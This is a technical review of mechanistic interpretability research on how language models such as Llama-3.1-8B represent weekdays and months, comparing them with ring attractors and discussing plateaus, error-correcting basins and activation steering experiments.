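Weekdays fit less neatly than months and hours. Transfers between tasks worked best if a sum of 5 stood for Monday, while steering worked best if 2 did. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the days have no standard numbering, and they do not claim to know which numbering the model uses. The effect of silencing the 28 neurons is still strong evidence that the model uses the same machinery for weekday questions as for addition.

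### Comparison with velocity integration

The brain's heading circuit and Llama-3.1-8B both start with a position in a cycle and a movement, and produce a new position. The table compares them step by step.

| Part of the process | Heading circuit | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Stored value | A bump that persists without input | "August", which remains in the prompt |
| Movement signal | Turning speed, for as long as the turn lasts | "Six", the whole distance at once |
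| Shift | Shifter cells move the bump through the angles in between | Neurons at layer 18 produce 14 in one step |
| New value | The same bump at a new angle | A sum, which later layers convert to "February" |
| Completed turns | Lost | Still present in the sum at layer 18 |

The model most closely resembles the offset-ring circuit in how it shifts a value. Many of the 28 neurons combine a starting point with a movement, as the circuit's rotation cells do. This similarity does not make the model a ring attractor, because any system that moves a stored value by a variable amount needs some interaction of this kind.

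The comparison does not hold for timing. A heading circuit integrates velocity, so at the same speed it takes longer to track a half turn than a slight one. The model receives the total distance as a word, so it has nothing to integrate, and it uses the same layer for a shift of one month as for a shift of twenty-four.

The model also ends up with the new value in a different place and form from the old one, whereas the ring's bump can turn again immediately from its new angle. August enters the model as a word near the bottom of the network, and February emerges near the top. To move on from February using the same neurons at layer 18, the model would first have to write "February" or something equivalent.

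A ring attractor treats all angles alike because its connections are symmetric. Llama-3.1-8B also has a nearly symmetric representation of the months, but it computes with numbers counted from January.

### What other models might do

Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama-3.1-8B, so another model could still rotate a state around a circle of twelve months or seven days. Mistral 7B has the necessary circles, but the tests by Engels and colleagues do not show how it adds. Even in Llama-3.1-8B, silencing the 28 neurons left accuracy on months at 37%, well above the 8% expected from guessing. Other parts of the model must therefore contribute, and the unexplained step from 14 to February could involve rotation.

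The questions were also narrow, since they all asked for a later time, never an earlier one or the distance between two dates. The model's accuracy depended on wording too, and fell to 19% when the question was about the month in which a pregnant woman would give birth.

Each question also gave the starting point and the distance in one short sentence and required only one update. A story that moves from Monday to "the next morning" and then to "two days later" would require two updates, and the model might track the day differently there.

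## A continuous ring or seven separate states

A ring attractor can hold any angle, but a week has only seven days. When researchers draw a weekday circle for a language model, they typically average the model's activations for each day and join the seven averages with a curve. The model may use the whole curve or only the seven points.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, propose that each value of a concept has its own representation, and that the match between values and representations is continuous. Values on a circle then produce a loop, values on an interval produce a curve with two ends, and seven separate values produce seven separate points. If a model represents the time of the week as a continuous quantity, its states should form a complete loop, including the arcs between the days. If it represents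 only which day it is, they should form seven points with no states on those arcs.

| | Continuous ring | Seven states |
|---|---|---|
| Real inputs between two days | Found all along the arcs | Rare or absent |
| Meaning of a point between two days | An intermediate value, such as midnight | None of its own |
| Output as the state moves around the ring | Changes steadily | Changes in seven steps |

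The early evidence was mixed. Engels and colleagues found that the days mostly sat at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbours. But when they added "very late on" before "Monday", the activation in Mistral 7B moved towards Tuesday, and "very early on" moved it towards Sunday. They took this as evidence that the circle represents time continuously. They also moved the state to points all over the disc and recorded which day the model then ranked highest. The top-ranked day depended on the angle, but this doesn't settle the question, because a map of top-ranked days would have sharp borders whether the ring was continuous or made of seven separate states.

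### The case for a continuous curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" They recorded the residual stream at layer 28 of 32, at the last token before the answer, and averaged it over all questions with the same answer. They joined the seven averages with a cubic spline.

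A cubic spline is a chain of cubic polynomial curves that passes exactly through the given points. Neighbouring curves meet with the same slope and curvature. For weekdays and months, the last curve joins the first in the same way. For letters and ages, which are ordinal, the researchers left the ends open. They asked for the letter one or two places later, and for the age of someone one to ten years older.

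They drew a second curve through the model's outputs. Each output was a list of probabilities, one for each day and one for all other words together. To measure the distance between two such lists, p and q, they used the Hellinger distance:

d(p, q) = (1/√2) · √( Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² ).

The distance is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no overlap. For example, certainty about Monday is 0.54 away from an even split between Monday and Tuesday. If the model were always certain, all seven outputs would be 1 apart and would have no order. The model's outputs form a loop because it gives most of its leftover probability to neighbouring days.

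Wurgaft and colleagues compared distances along the two curves, then steered the model along the first. The table gives their results for all four concepts. The last two rows show how far the outputs were from the curve of natural outputs during steering, so lower is better.

| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with output distances, along the curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
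| Correlation with output distances, in a straight line | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Straying, steering along the curve | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Straying, steering in a straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |

The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Distance along either curve grows with the number of days, letters or years between two points, so any two curves that pass through the same values in the same order, at fairly even intervals, will correlate strongly. Both curves are also interpolated between the days, so the correlation doesn't show what the model does with an intermediate activation.

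The steering experiment does test this, by moving the activation from one average to another in 50 steps and letting the model finish its computation each time. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, probability passed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along a straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days. On an ideal weekday circle, the straight line from Monday to Thursday bypasses the two days in between and comes within 0.22 radii of the centre. Steering along the curve may also have had an advantage because it replaced only 64 dimensions of the activation, whereas straight-line steering replaced the whole activation.

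Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. The search started from a straight line. For all four concepts, the activations they found were closer to the fitted curve than that line was, though the match was weakest for ages.

These results show that the order of the values shapes the model's output. But the method produced equally smooth transitions on a grid of 25 arbitrary nouns, which the model had learned from a long sequence of words in its prompt. There is no intermediate value between two of those nouns, so a smooth transition doesn't show that the points in between mean anything.

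### The case for seven states

In *Spokes, not a Ring* (October 2026), Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim used the same model and kind of spline but steered near the bottom of the network. Their main prompts were 20 sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", each in seven versions, one for each day. They changed the layer 2 activation at the word for the day and measured the effect at the full stop. They avoided questions about weekdays because these push the model to name a day, which might itself make the response look discrete. Weekday words had 74% of the probability after a weekday question, but only 2% after these sentences.

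As the state moved around the ring at constant speed, the output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. This contrast grew from layer to layer, so it did not arise only at the final output.

Gupta and colleagues then used the Jacobian to measure how sensitive layer 28 is to small changes at layer 2, along the ring, inside it and outside it. Sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day. The minima extended inwards and outwards like the spokes of a wheel, hence the paper's title. The table shows how many times more sensitive the model was between the days than at them.

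| Direction of the push | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random direction unrelated to the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The effect is large only for pushes along the ring, and it is weak in GPT-2 XL. Even a ratio of 3.7 does not amount to a flat step. Suppose an angle θ at layer 2, measured from one of the days, produces the later angle

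θ − 4.7° · sin 7θ,

which has about this ratio. A push of 10° away from a day then moves the later angle by 5.6°, while a move of 10° across the middle of an arc moves it by 15.4°. In this example, the later layers compress differences near a day without removing them.

The seven weekday words in the model's vocabulary strengthen the pattern of seven minima but do not fully explain it. When Gupta and colleagues removed those words from the output, with and without a leading space, and recalculated the probabilities, the effect shrank considerably, but the seven peaks remained. The peaks also appeared in random sets of other words. The words with the most regular sevenfold pattern were not weekdays, and their output vectors were no more similar to the weekday vectors than those of random words were.

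### What lies between the days

Time of day is the most natural candidate for a value between Monday and Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 different hours. If the ring represented the week continuously, the hours of each day would spread across that day's whole share of the circle, up to about 26° on either side of the day's average. The largest shift was 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Early hours moved the state towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had found, but phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

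The model does represent the hour, but about 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the ring. To see which directions matter, the researchers calculated the hour the model expected in unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". On a continuous ring, moving the state halfway to a neighbouring day should change the expected hour by about 12 hours. The move changed it by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A push of the same size along the direction that separates "late" from "early", with its component along the ring removed, changed it by 1.1 hours one way and 1.8 hours the other.

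A point between two days could instead mean that the model is unsure which is right. Gupta and colleagues tested this with 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying the days and the balance between them. If the model averaged the two days, an even split between Monday and Wednesday would produce a state pointing towards Tuesday, at 62% of the full radius. But the activations stayed near the spoke of one of the two named days. They moved inwards as the odds became more even, and at an even split they were 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence was certain. Their angle relative to the nearest spoke hardly changed.

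An average over all these activations would have fallen between the two days, even though few individual activations did. Plotting only averages can therefore suggest intermediate states that the model rarely uses. The evidence is less clear for neighbouring days, because their spokes are so close together that the two groups overlap.

Wurgaft and colleagues also found that uncertainty had a separate dimension. Llama 3.1 70B became less certain when asked to add larger numbers of days, and the averages formed a stack of circles, one for each range of numbers. Steering around several of these circles still moved the output through the days in order.

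Gupta and colleagues looked for intermediate states in about 33,000 excerpts of ordinary web text that ended in a weekday. At first, the activations seemed to fill the arcs between days, because those for the same day had a typical spread of 0.65 ring radii and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. The researchers then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven activations. This reduced the spread to 0.23 radii and left seven distinct clusters. The preceding text had mostly shifted all seven days together, rather than moving one day towards another.

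This test could still miss some intermediate states. Each excerpt ended with the weekday, so a later word, such as "night" in "Wednesday night", could not affect the activation. The researchers measured at the weekday because the ring is clearest there and shrinks to about a tenth of its size at later tokens.

### How both results can hold

Wurgaft and colleagues steered the representation of the answer shortly before the model gave it, whereas Gupta and colleagues steered the representation of the day named in the prompt and let 26 layers process the result.

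Close to the output, almost any gradual change in the activation produces a gradual change in the probabilities. If a straight path between two unrelated words changes the difference between their scores steadily from 4 to −4, the probability of the first word falls from 98% to 88%, 50%, 12% and 2% at equal intervals. This happens even if the model has no state between the two words. A change near the bottom of the network still passes through many later layers, which can amplify some differences and suppress others. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports the same dependence on depth for activation plateaus, regions where small changes barely affect later layers, which become more pronounced as the distance between the push and the measurement grows.

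The choice of prompts does not explain the disagreement. When Gupta and colleagues switched to the weekday questions, steering the named day at layer 2 still produced steps, with a ratio of 3.56 along the ring. Steering the answer position at layer 28 produced a smooth change. This comparison has to vary both the layer and the token, because the answer position does not yet contain the answer at layer 2. Steering the answer position had no effect until layer 18, and steering the named day stopped working by layer 22.

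### What remains in dispute

Weekdays are a hard case for the continuous hypothesis because language divides the week into seven named days. One state per day would be enough to represent them, and discrete states also resist noise better than a continuous ring. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not extend to concepts such as colour.

The seven points also don't determine the path between them, so the spline may pass through regions where real activations do not occur, even if a different path would not. The map of spokes covers paths inside and outside the fitted ring, but not paths that go into other dimensions. This objection also applies to the case for continuity, because both studies interpolate between averages.

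Finally, low sensitivity may not mark a genuine state. The idea that it does comes partly from *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), which found that trained models have regions where small changes barely affect the output. The regions seemed to match differences in meaning, and untrained models did not have them. However, Gupta and colleagues note that the cause of such regions is still unclear. The 2024 paper also found that a path between two different prompts typically crosses one sharp boundary. Steps between Monday and Tuesday may therefore reflect how trained models respond to most changes. To interpret them, researchers need to know whether a continuous concept also produces steps.

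### Tests on values that vary continuously

Temperature would make a good test. Researchers could fit a curve to activations for some temperatures and leave out others. Activations for sentences about the omitted temperatures should then fall at the predicted places on the curve. Steering to those places at an early layer should make the model respond as if it had read the omitted temperatures. Sensitivity should also not dip at the temperatures used to fit the curve. Several studies have done parts of this test.

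To examine whether real inputs fill the loop, Modell and colleagues put every date of the year through an OpenAI model that turns text into vectors. The dates formed a loop, and distances along it had a 0.97 correlation with distances in the calendar. Colours formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel, but their distances matched less well. The dates fill their loop much more densely than the weekdays fill theirs, but the study did not test whether a model uses the positions on it.

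Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 19 along curves for temperature and colour. As they moved the state along the temperature curve, the model's description changed smoothly through words such as "cold", "warm" and "hot", which fits a continuous representation. Steering from Wednesday to Thursday in the same experiment was also smooth, so smoothness at that layer cannot distinguish how the model represents temperature from how it represents weekdays.

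In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) fitted a curve directly to the activations for thousands of songs, films and books, rather than interpolating between a few averages. The release dates he used included fractions of a year. Steering Llama 2-7b along this curve made it more likely to give a release year within two years of the target. The effect was strongest at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work, and had disappeared by layer 20. This is evidence that the model uses such a curve well before its output. But the targets were whole years, so the experiment did not test the points between them.

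The clearest example of meaningful intermediate states comes from a small vision network. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict the next video frame of a car in a valley, where the car's position varies continuously. They fitted a curve to the network's activations and steered along it. The decoded images showed the car moving smoothly up the hill, through positions between the start and the end. Straight-line steering gave blurred images and then a sudden jump. (They also report a correlation of 0.996 between activation and output distances, but they calculated these "outputs" from the activations themselves, so the images are better evidence.)

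The car's position is an ordinal value, yet its curve closed into a loop. The network's activations were similar for the wall at one end and the goal at the other, apparently because both look distinctive. A loop in a plot therefore does not prove that the value is cyclic.

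## Whether later layers undo a push

If a model still gives its usual answer after an experimenter pushes an activation, later layers may have removed the push or kept it in a form that doesn't affect the answer. Studies of this question often call their results error correction or attractors, but the studies measure different things.

### Plateaus, contraction and attractors

Suppose a model's states for Friday and Saturday are 10 units apart halfway up the network, and an experimenter pushes the Friday state by 2 units. The table shows three ways the model could still answer "Friday".

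| | From Friday to pushed Friday | From Friday to Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| At the push | 2 | 10 |
| Later, with a plateau alone | 2 | 10 |
| Later, with contraction alone | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Later, with separate attractors | 0.5 | 10 |

On a plateau, small pushes barely change the output. Researchers can find a plateau by gradually increasing the push and recording the size at which the output starts to respond. Even when the output barely changes, the full push may remain in directions that don't affect the output.

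To show contraction, researchers must measure the distance between the pushed run and an unpushed run at each later layer and find that it shrinks. In the table, every distance shrinks fourfold, so the push stays the same size relative to the gap between the two days.

If a model has attractors, different states that represent Friday move closer together but remain separate from those that represent Saturday. To show this, researchers have to start from many states, including some far from any natural state, and find that they converge on a few common places. Because a transformer has a limited number of layers, researchers can only show that states approach these places, not that they would stay there.

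### Pushes that fade with depth

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, set the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B to values it would not normally take. They found the two directions in which its activations vary most across texts and layers, and laid a grid of points over the plane spanned by those directions. At a chosen layer, they replaced the activation with one of these points and followed it through the next six layers. The prompt was "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that."

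After a push at layer 7, 15 or 23, the activation moved back towards its normal course. After a push at layer 0, it often ended up far from that course. A push at layer 31 had an even more drastic effect, and almost nothing remained to correct it because layer 31 is the last of the model's 32 layers.

This evidence is suggestive but weak. It comes from one prompt and covers two of the model's 4,096 dimensions. The replacement also set everything outside the plane to its average, and a return within the plane doesn't show that the model recovered the rest. Fernando and Guitchounts caution that such large jumps may not reveal how the model responds to subtler changes.

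In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added vectors for concepts such as "betrayal" to the instruction-tuned version of the same model and compared the residual stream with that of an undisturbed run. Over later layers, the cosine similarity between the two streams returned towards 1, and the part of their difference along the added vector decayed roughly exponentially.

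Both measurements could change in this way even if the push kept its full size. The residual stream normally grows longer from layer to layer. If it has length 10 and the push adds 5 at a right angle, the cosine similarity is 0.89. Once the stream has grown to length 50, the same push gives a similarity of 0.995. Similarly, a layer that rotates the push by 90° reduces its component along the added vector to zero without making the push any smaller. Rotation is common in this model. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* found that about 98% of the eigenvalues of the layers' average Jacobians come in complex pairs, which rotate a push as well as stretching or shrinking it.

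Hahami and colleagues also found that a push can still leave a trace after it fades along its original direction. They added a vector to one of five sentences at layer 2. In the next layer, every attention head's attention increased most for that sentence. The researchers could read the sentence's number from the last token 28% of the time at layer 4 and 72% at layer 20, compared with 20% by guessing. The push's location therefore became easier to read in the same layers that weakened the push along its original direction.

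Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, tested ten models. In each, Guda found the few directions in which activations differ most between prompts, after setting aside the direction of the predicted word. A rotation at an early layer turned the part of the activation along these directions by about 102°. By the second-to-last layer, this part was 0.2° to 1.7° from its usual direction in seven models and 1.8° to 4.7° from it in the other three, which use only some of their weights for each token. With more varied prompts, one of these three remained up to about 30° off.

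An angle has the same weakness as a cosine similarity, because it shrinks if later layers add a long vector in the usual direction. The recovery was also limited to a narrow part of the activation. When Guda scrambled the thousands of remaining directions while preserving their overall length, only 6% of the generated texts stayed the same. Only 2.5% broke down, and most of the rest were coherent but different. The models evidently did not return to their original course, but they usually reached another state from which they could write normally.

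### Basins around natural activations

A model with many separate basins would behave in this way. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, looked for such basins in three models by sending circles of activations through them. Each circle starts from an activation x that the model produced for ordinary text:

γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ).

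Here ‖x‖ is the length of x, x̂ is the unit vector in the direction of x, and u is a unit vector perpendicular to x. The circle passes through x at θ = 0, ‖x‖u at 90° and −x at 180°. Every vector on the circle has the same length as x, so the test changes only the direction of the activation.

The researchers then sent every point through a block f of one or more layers, which gives a new closed curve, η(θ) = f(γ(θ)). They measured its speed,

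‖dη/dθ‖,

which indicates how far apart the block moves neighbouring points. If the block changed nothing, the speed would be ‖x‖ all the way round.

The speed was low around natural activations and peaked at about 90° to either side. For a single layer, however, artificial activations gave much the same result. Finlayson and colleagues made "Gaussian" activations by drawing random vectors with the same averages and correlations as natural ones, and "shuffled" activations by taking each coordinate from a randomly chosen natural activation.

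The difference between natural and artificial activations appeared when a circle passed through two of them and the block had several layers. Between two natural activations, the speed rose to a barrier, so each had its own low-speed basin. Two artificial activations generally shared one basin. The table shows how well barrier height distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones. Each score is the probability that a random natural pair has a higher barrier than a random artificial pair, so 0.5 is chance level.

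| Compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian pairs | 0.963 | 0.984 | 0.938 |
| Shuffled pairs | 0.980 | 0.996 | 0.986 |

Low speed here means low relative to the surroundings, so a block can expand distances even where its speed is low. Suppose a block triples distances close to each of two natural activations and stretches the gap between them sixfold overall. The speed will then have two basins with a barrier between them. If the activations start 10 units apart and a push moves one of them by 1 unit, the block enlarges the push to 3 units and the gap to 60. The push falls from 10% of the gap to 5%, which makes the two states easier to tell apart.

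Finlayson and colleagues also measured how much each activation's length changed. Natural activations grew moderately as they passed through the layers, while artificial ones often shrank. After more layers, the artificial activations' growth approached the natural rate, and circles drawn around them came to resemble those around natural activations.

This is better evidence for attraction than the return of a single pushed run, because the starting points were not small disturbances of a natural state. It shows convergence towards natural behaviour in these respects, but two activations can grow at the same rate and still represent quite different things. In some experiments, the researchers also removed all the preceding text except the marker that opens the sequence, so the basins they found there cannot come from the model rereading its prompt.

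### Why some directions might need correction

Researchers have a theoretical reason to expect some correction. They commonly assume that language models represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles to each other, so each active feature produces a small false reading for many others.

Active features cause small false readings of inactive ones because their directions overlap, and these errors add up. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine similarity of 1/64, or about 0.016. If 100 features are active with a strength of 1, the false reading for an inactive feature will typically be about √100/64 ≈ 0.16. A layer that used such readings would pass the errors on to the next layer. To keep the errors from building up, the model has to suppress small readings spread over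 many features but still respond when a single feature changes.

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, by da Silva and Heimersheim, tests this prediction. The researchers rotated an activation at layer 2 towards a chosen direction, keeping its length constant, and measured the resulting change at the second-to-last layer. They took the rotation angle at which this change passed a set threshold as the edge of the plateau. They repeated the test with mixtures of two directions.

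Let a and b be the sizes of the push along the two directions, each as a fraction of the push that would reach the edge by itself. The researchers fitted the edge of the plateau with the curve

aᵖ + bᵖ = 1.

If p is 2, an even mixture reaches the edge at the same total size as a push along one direction. In general, an even mixture has to be larger by a factor of

2^(1/2 − 1/p).

This is 1.05 for p = 2.3 and 1.12 for p = 3, and it approaches 1.41 as p goes to infinity. In that limit, each direction has its own threshold, and a push along one does not bring the other closer to its threshold.

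An exponent of 2 cannot protect features in superposition, because they outnumber the activation's dimensions. With that exponent, the model's response would depend on a fixed matrix with at most one independent direction per dimension, so it could not favour all the features over their mixtures, as it could with an exponent above 2.

The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B.

| Directions | Median exponent |
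|---|---|
| Differences between prompts that contrast one concept, such as gender | 2.30 |
| Directions from a sparse autoencoder | 2.19 |
| Directions chosen for their large effect on later layers | 2.16 |
| Random directions | 2.02 |
| Differences between randomly paired prompts | 2.02 |
| Main directions of variation in the activations | 1.97 |

The result for contrasting prompts also held in five other models. When the researchers gradually rotated the directions from these prompts towards random ones, the exponent fell to about 2. The comparison with randomly paired prompts is especially useful because both sets of directions are differences between real activations, but only one set follows a concept.

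The effect is small, though. With an exponent of 2.3, a push split evenly between two features has to be only about 5% larger than a push along one. If the same formula held for an even mixture of 100 features, the push would have to be 35% larger.

The true exponent may be higher, since the tested directions only approximate the model's features. In a small artificial network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 for the true feature directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

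Da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus may have a cause other than error correction, such as broad basins or a mechanism that returns activations to a curved surface on which natural ones lie. The exponent cannot distinguish between these explanations because it measures how strongly the model responds to different pushes, not where the pushed states go.

### When one layer opposes the previous one

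Successive layers also partly cancel each other, and this is easy to mistake for the pull of an attractor. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, the vectors from adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two vectors are equally long, the second layer cancels about a fifth of what the first one wrote. Layers farther apart did not oppose each other on average. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern.

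The opposition develops during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent from an early checkpoint but visible about a fifth of the way through. It also depends directly on the preceding layer's contribution. The next layer opposed that contribution more when Patrawala and colleagues strengthened it and less when they weakened it.

The researchers used the next layer's Jacobian, in a version that ignores rotation, to see which parts of the previous layer's vector that layer opposes. They examined how it acts on the vector's main components. The eigenvalues clustered around −1 and 0.5. An eigenvalue describes what the layer adds to a push, so −1 means that the layer removes the push completely and 0.5 means that it makes the push 50% larger. The researchers suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this directly.

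A later layer can oppose an earlier layer's contribution without bringing states closer together. Suppose one layer writes (4, 4). The next layer removes the first number and increases the second by half, so it adds (−4, 2), which leaves (0, 6). The cosine similarity between the two contributions is −0.32, which is strong opposition. If an experimenter doubles the first contribution to (8, 8), the next layer turns it into (0, 12). The two runs were 5.7 units apart before the second layer and are 6 units apart after it.

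An attractor would have to bring both runs towards the same state. In the example, the second layer responds to what the first one wrote, and one part of the difference between the runs disappears while the other grows. This could contribute to an attractor if later layers removed the remaining difference, but a negative cosine similarity between adjacent layers does not show that they do.

### Looking for attractors directly

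Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, set out a formal test. They looked for directions u that a simplified layer would leave unchanged:

Vu + Φ(u) = ρu.

The matrix V stands for attention, Φ(u) is the output of the MLP, and ρ is a number. At such a point, the layer may change the activation's length but not its direction. The researchers then calculated what would happen to a small change in direction if the same layer were applied repeatedly. The point is an attractor if every such change shrinks, and a saddle if some shrink while others grow.

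They found 140 approximate points of this kind in two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models. Of these, 116 looked like saddles, 16 seemed to repel nearby states in every direction, and 8 looked like attractors. None had the neutral directions that a ring would need. These labels are tentative, since the points are not exact solutions and a transformer doesn't apply one layer repeatedly. The result is also compatible with the basins that Finlayson and colleagues found, which appeared along particular circles and over several different layers.

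### What a neutral ring would need

The evidence so far favours the view that later layers move a pushed state towards one of many separate regions, rather than back to one fixed course. The seven weekday regions fit this pattern. A ring attractor would need later layers to correct pushes across the ring but not along it. For example, if each of 26 layers removed 10% of a push across the ring, about 6% of it would remain at the end, while a push along the ring would remain in full.

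Unequal decay of this kind is quite possible in a transformer. In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* found that 17% to 30% of the eigenvalues made a push grow, and most of the others made it shrink. Over the whole network, small changes in all 4,096 dimensions ended up in the equivalent of about seven directions. Training produces much of this narrowing. In OLMo 3 7B, the equivalent number of directions was about 326 before training and 42 afterwards.

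Eigenvalues don't explain most of it, just as they didn't predict the growth in the two-layer example at the start. Keeping every layer's eigenvalues but removing the rest of its structure raised the number for Llama from about 7 to 45.

However, this number measures how unequal the changes are, not whether they shrink. If a network made changes along one of ten directions 100 times larger and left those along the other nine the same, the number would be about 1, even though no change had shrunk. The study also didn't examine weekdays, so it is unclear whether changes along a weekday circle are among those that last.

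No published study appears to have compared how quickly pushes along and across a weekday or month circle decay. *Spokes, not a Ring* comes closest, but it compared the response to each type of push at the days with the response between them, so it doesn't show whether a push along the ring outlasts an equal push across it. Its results do count against a perfectly neutral ring in Llama and Mistral, because a push along such a ring should have the same effect everywhere.

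Finlayson and colleagues describe separate basins, but expect a more complicated picture for very similar activations, such as those for one word in slightly different contexts, which may lie on a continuous surface. Weekdays are also similar to one another in many respects, so barriers between randomly chosen activations don't show whether there is a barrier between Monday and Tuesday.

A direct test would start with small, equal pushes along and across the ring at the token for the day. At each later layer, researchers would split the remaining difference between the pushed and unpushed activations into parts along and across that layer's own ring, then divide each part by the ring's size. If the sentence doesn't reveal the day earlier, pushing at the day's own token prevents later layers from reading the original day again at that position.

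The model would have the main property of a ring attractor only if, wherever on the ring a push began, the part of the push along the ring lasted and the part across it faded.

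## Steering and how long its effect lasts

Steering experiments can test whether a stored value lies on a neutral ring, in one of several basins or at a single attractor. Suppose a model stores Monday at 0° on a weekday circle and an experimenter pushes the state towards Tuesday at 51.4°. The border between the two days is at 25.7°.

On a neutral ring, the effect of any push lasts. If the ring has seven basins, one for each day, a push from Monday lasts only if it moves the state past the border between Monday and Tuesday, and the state then continues to Tuesday. If Monday is the only attractor, the effect of every push fades, for instance because later layers read the word "Monday" in the prompt again.

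The model's answer alone may not distinguish these cases. A state at 30° is closer to Tuesday than to Monday, so the model would probably answer "Tuesday" whether the ring is neutral or has seven basins. Pushing the state twice would distinguish them. The table assumes that the model names the nearest day and that the state has time to settle after each push.

| Push from Monday | Neutral ring | Seven basins | Single attractor |
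|---|---|---|---|
| 20° once | 20°, "Monday" | 0°, "Monday" | 0°, "Monday" |
| 30° once | 30°, "Tuesday" | 51.4°, "Tuesday" | 0°, "Monday" |
| 20° twice, far apart | 40°, "Tuesday" | 0°, "Monday" | 0°, "Monday" |

A transformer may have too few layers for the state to settle. If each layer removed 2% of a push, 67% would remain after 20 layers, and the ring would look almost neutral.

### Moving one token into another basin

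Finlayson and colleagues, who found separate basins around natural activations, also tested whether steering moves activations from one basin to another. To make a steering vector, they took the average activation of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model, after harmful requests and subtracted its average after harmless ones. Adding this vector makes the model more likely to refuse.

Researchers usually add such a vector at every token. Finlayson and colleagues added it only at the first token of the answer to "Why is the sky blue?", but more strongly, so that the activation landed in the refusal basin. The model refused to answer, and most of the later activations also fell in that basin without further steering.

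A threshold would produce this, but so could the text the model has already written. Even an unsteered model tends to continue refusing once its answer begins with a refusal.

The researchers avoided this problem in a second experiment by looking only at the next token. They steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese at layer 16, using the difference between its average activations for Wikipedia articles in the two languages. Activations in the first basin along this direction led to English tokens, and those in the second led to Chinese tokens.

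A fixed push can therefore be too weak for some tokens and too strong for others. Finlayson and colleagues chose the strength separately for each token so that the push ended at the lowest point of the neighbouring basin. They compared this method with two fixed strengths and with the best strength for each token, found by trial. The table shows the percentage of next tokens that were Chinese and the percentage that were clearly not Chinese. The rest, such as punctuation, belonged to no particular language.

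| Strength of the push | Wikipedia: Chinese | Wikipedia: not Chinese | Web text: Chinese | Web text: not Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 59.2 | 17.2 | 58.6 | 18.7 |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1 | 11.2 | 74.8 | 8.2 |
| Chosen from the basins | 69.1 | 10.6 | 77.9 | 6.6 |
| Best for each token | 79.1 | 4.4 | 82.4 | 3.9 |

Using the basins helped most on web text, where it cut the share of non-Chinese tokens by about a fifth compared with the tuned strength. On Wikipedia the gain was small, and the best strength was often not at the lowest point.

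The result supports a threshold between the languages. It is weaker evidence that the Chinese basin attracts activations, because choosing the steering strength separately for each token could help whenever tokens start at different distances from the threshold. The result also doesn't show how long the change lasts, since the experiment ended after one token.

### Adding a vector and taking it away again

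If a push quickly puts the model into a state that sustains itself, the effect should survive when the experimenter removes the push at a later layer. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested this with function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as translation.

Their prompts gave ten examples of a task, followed by a new word. For English-to-Spanish translation, they shuffled the Spanish words, so "dog" might appear with "gato" (cat). They built a vector by averaging the outputs of one or a few attention heads over prompts with correct examples, then added it at the last token of the shuffled prompts to make the model translate the new word correctly.

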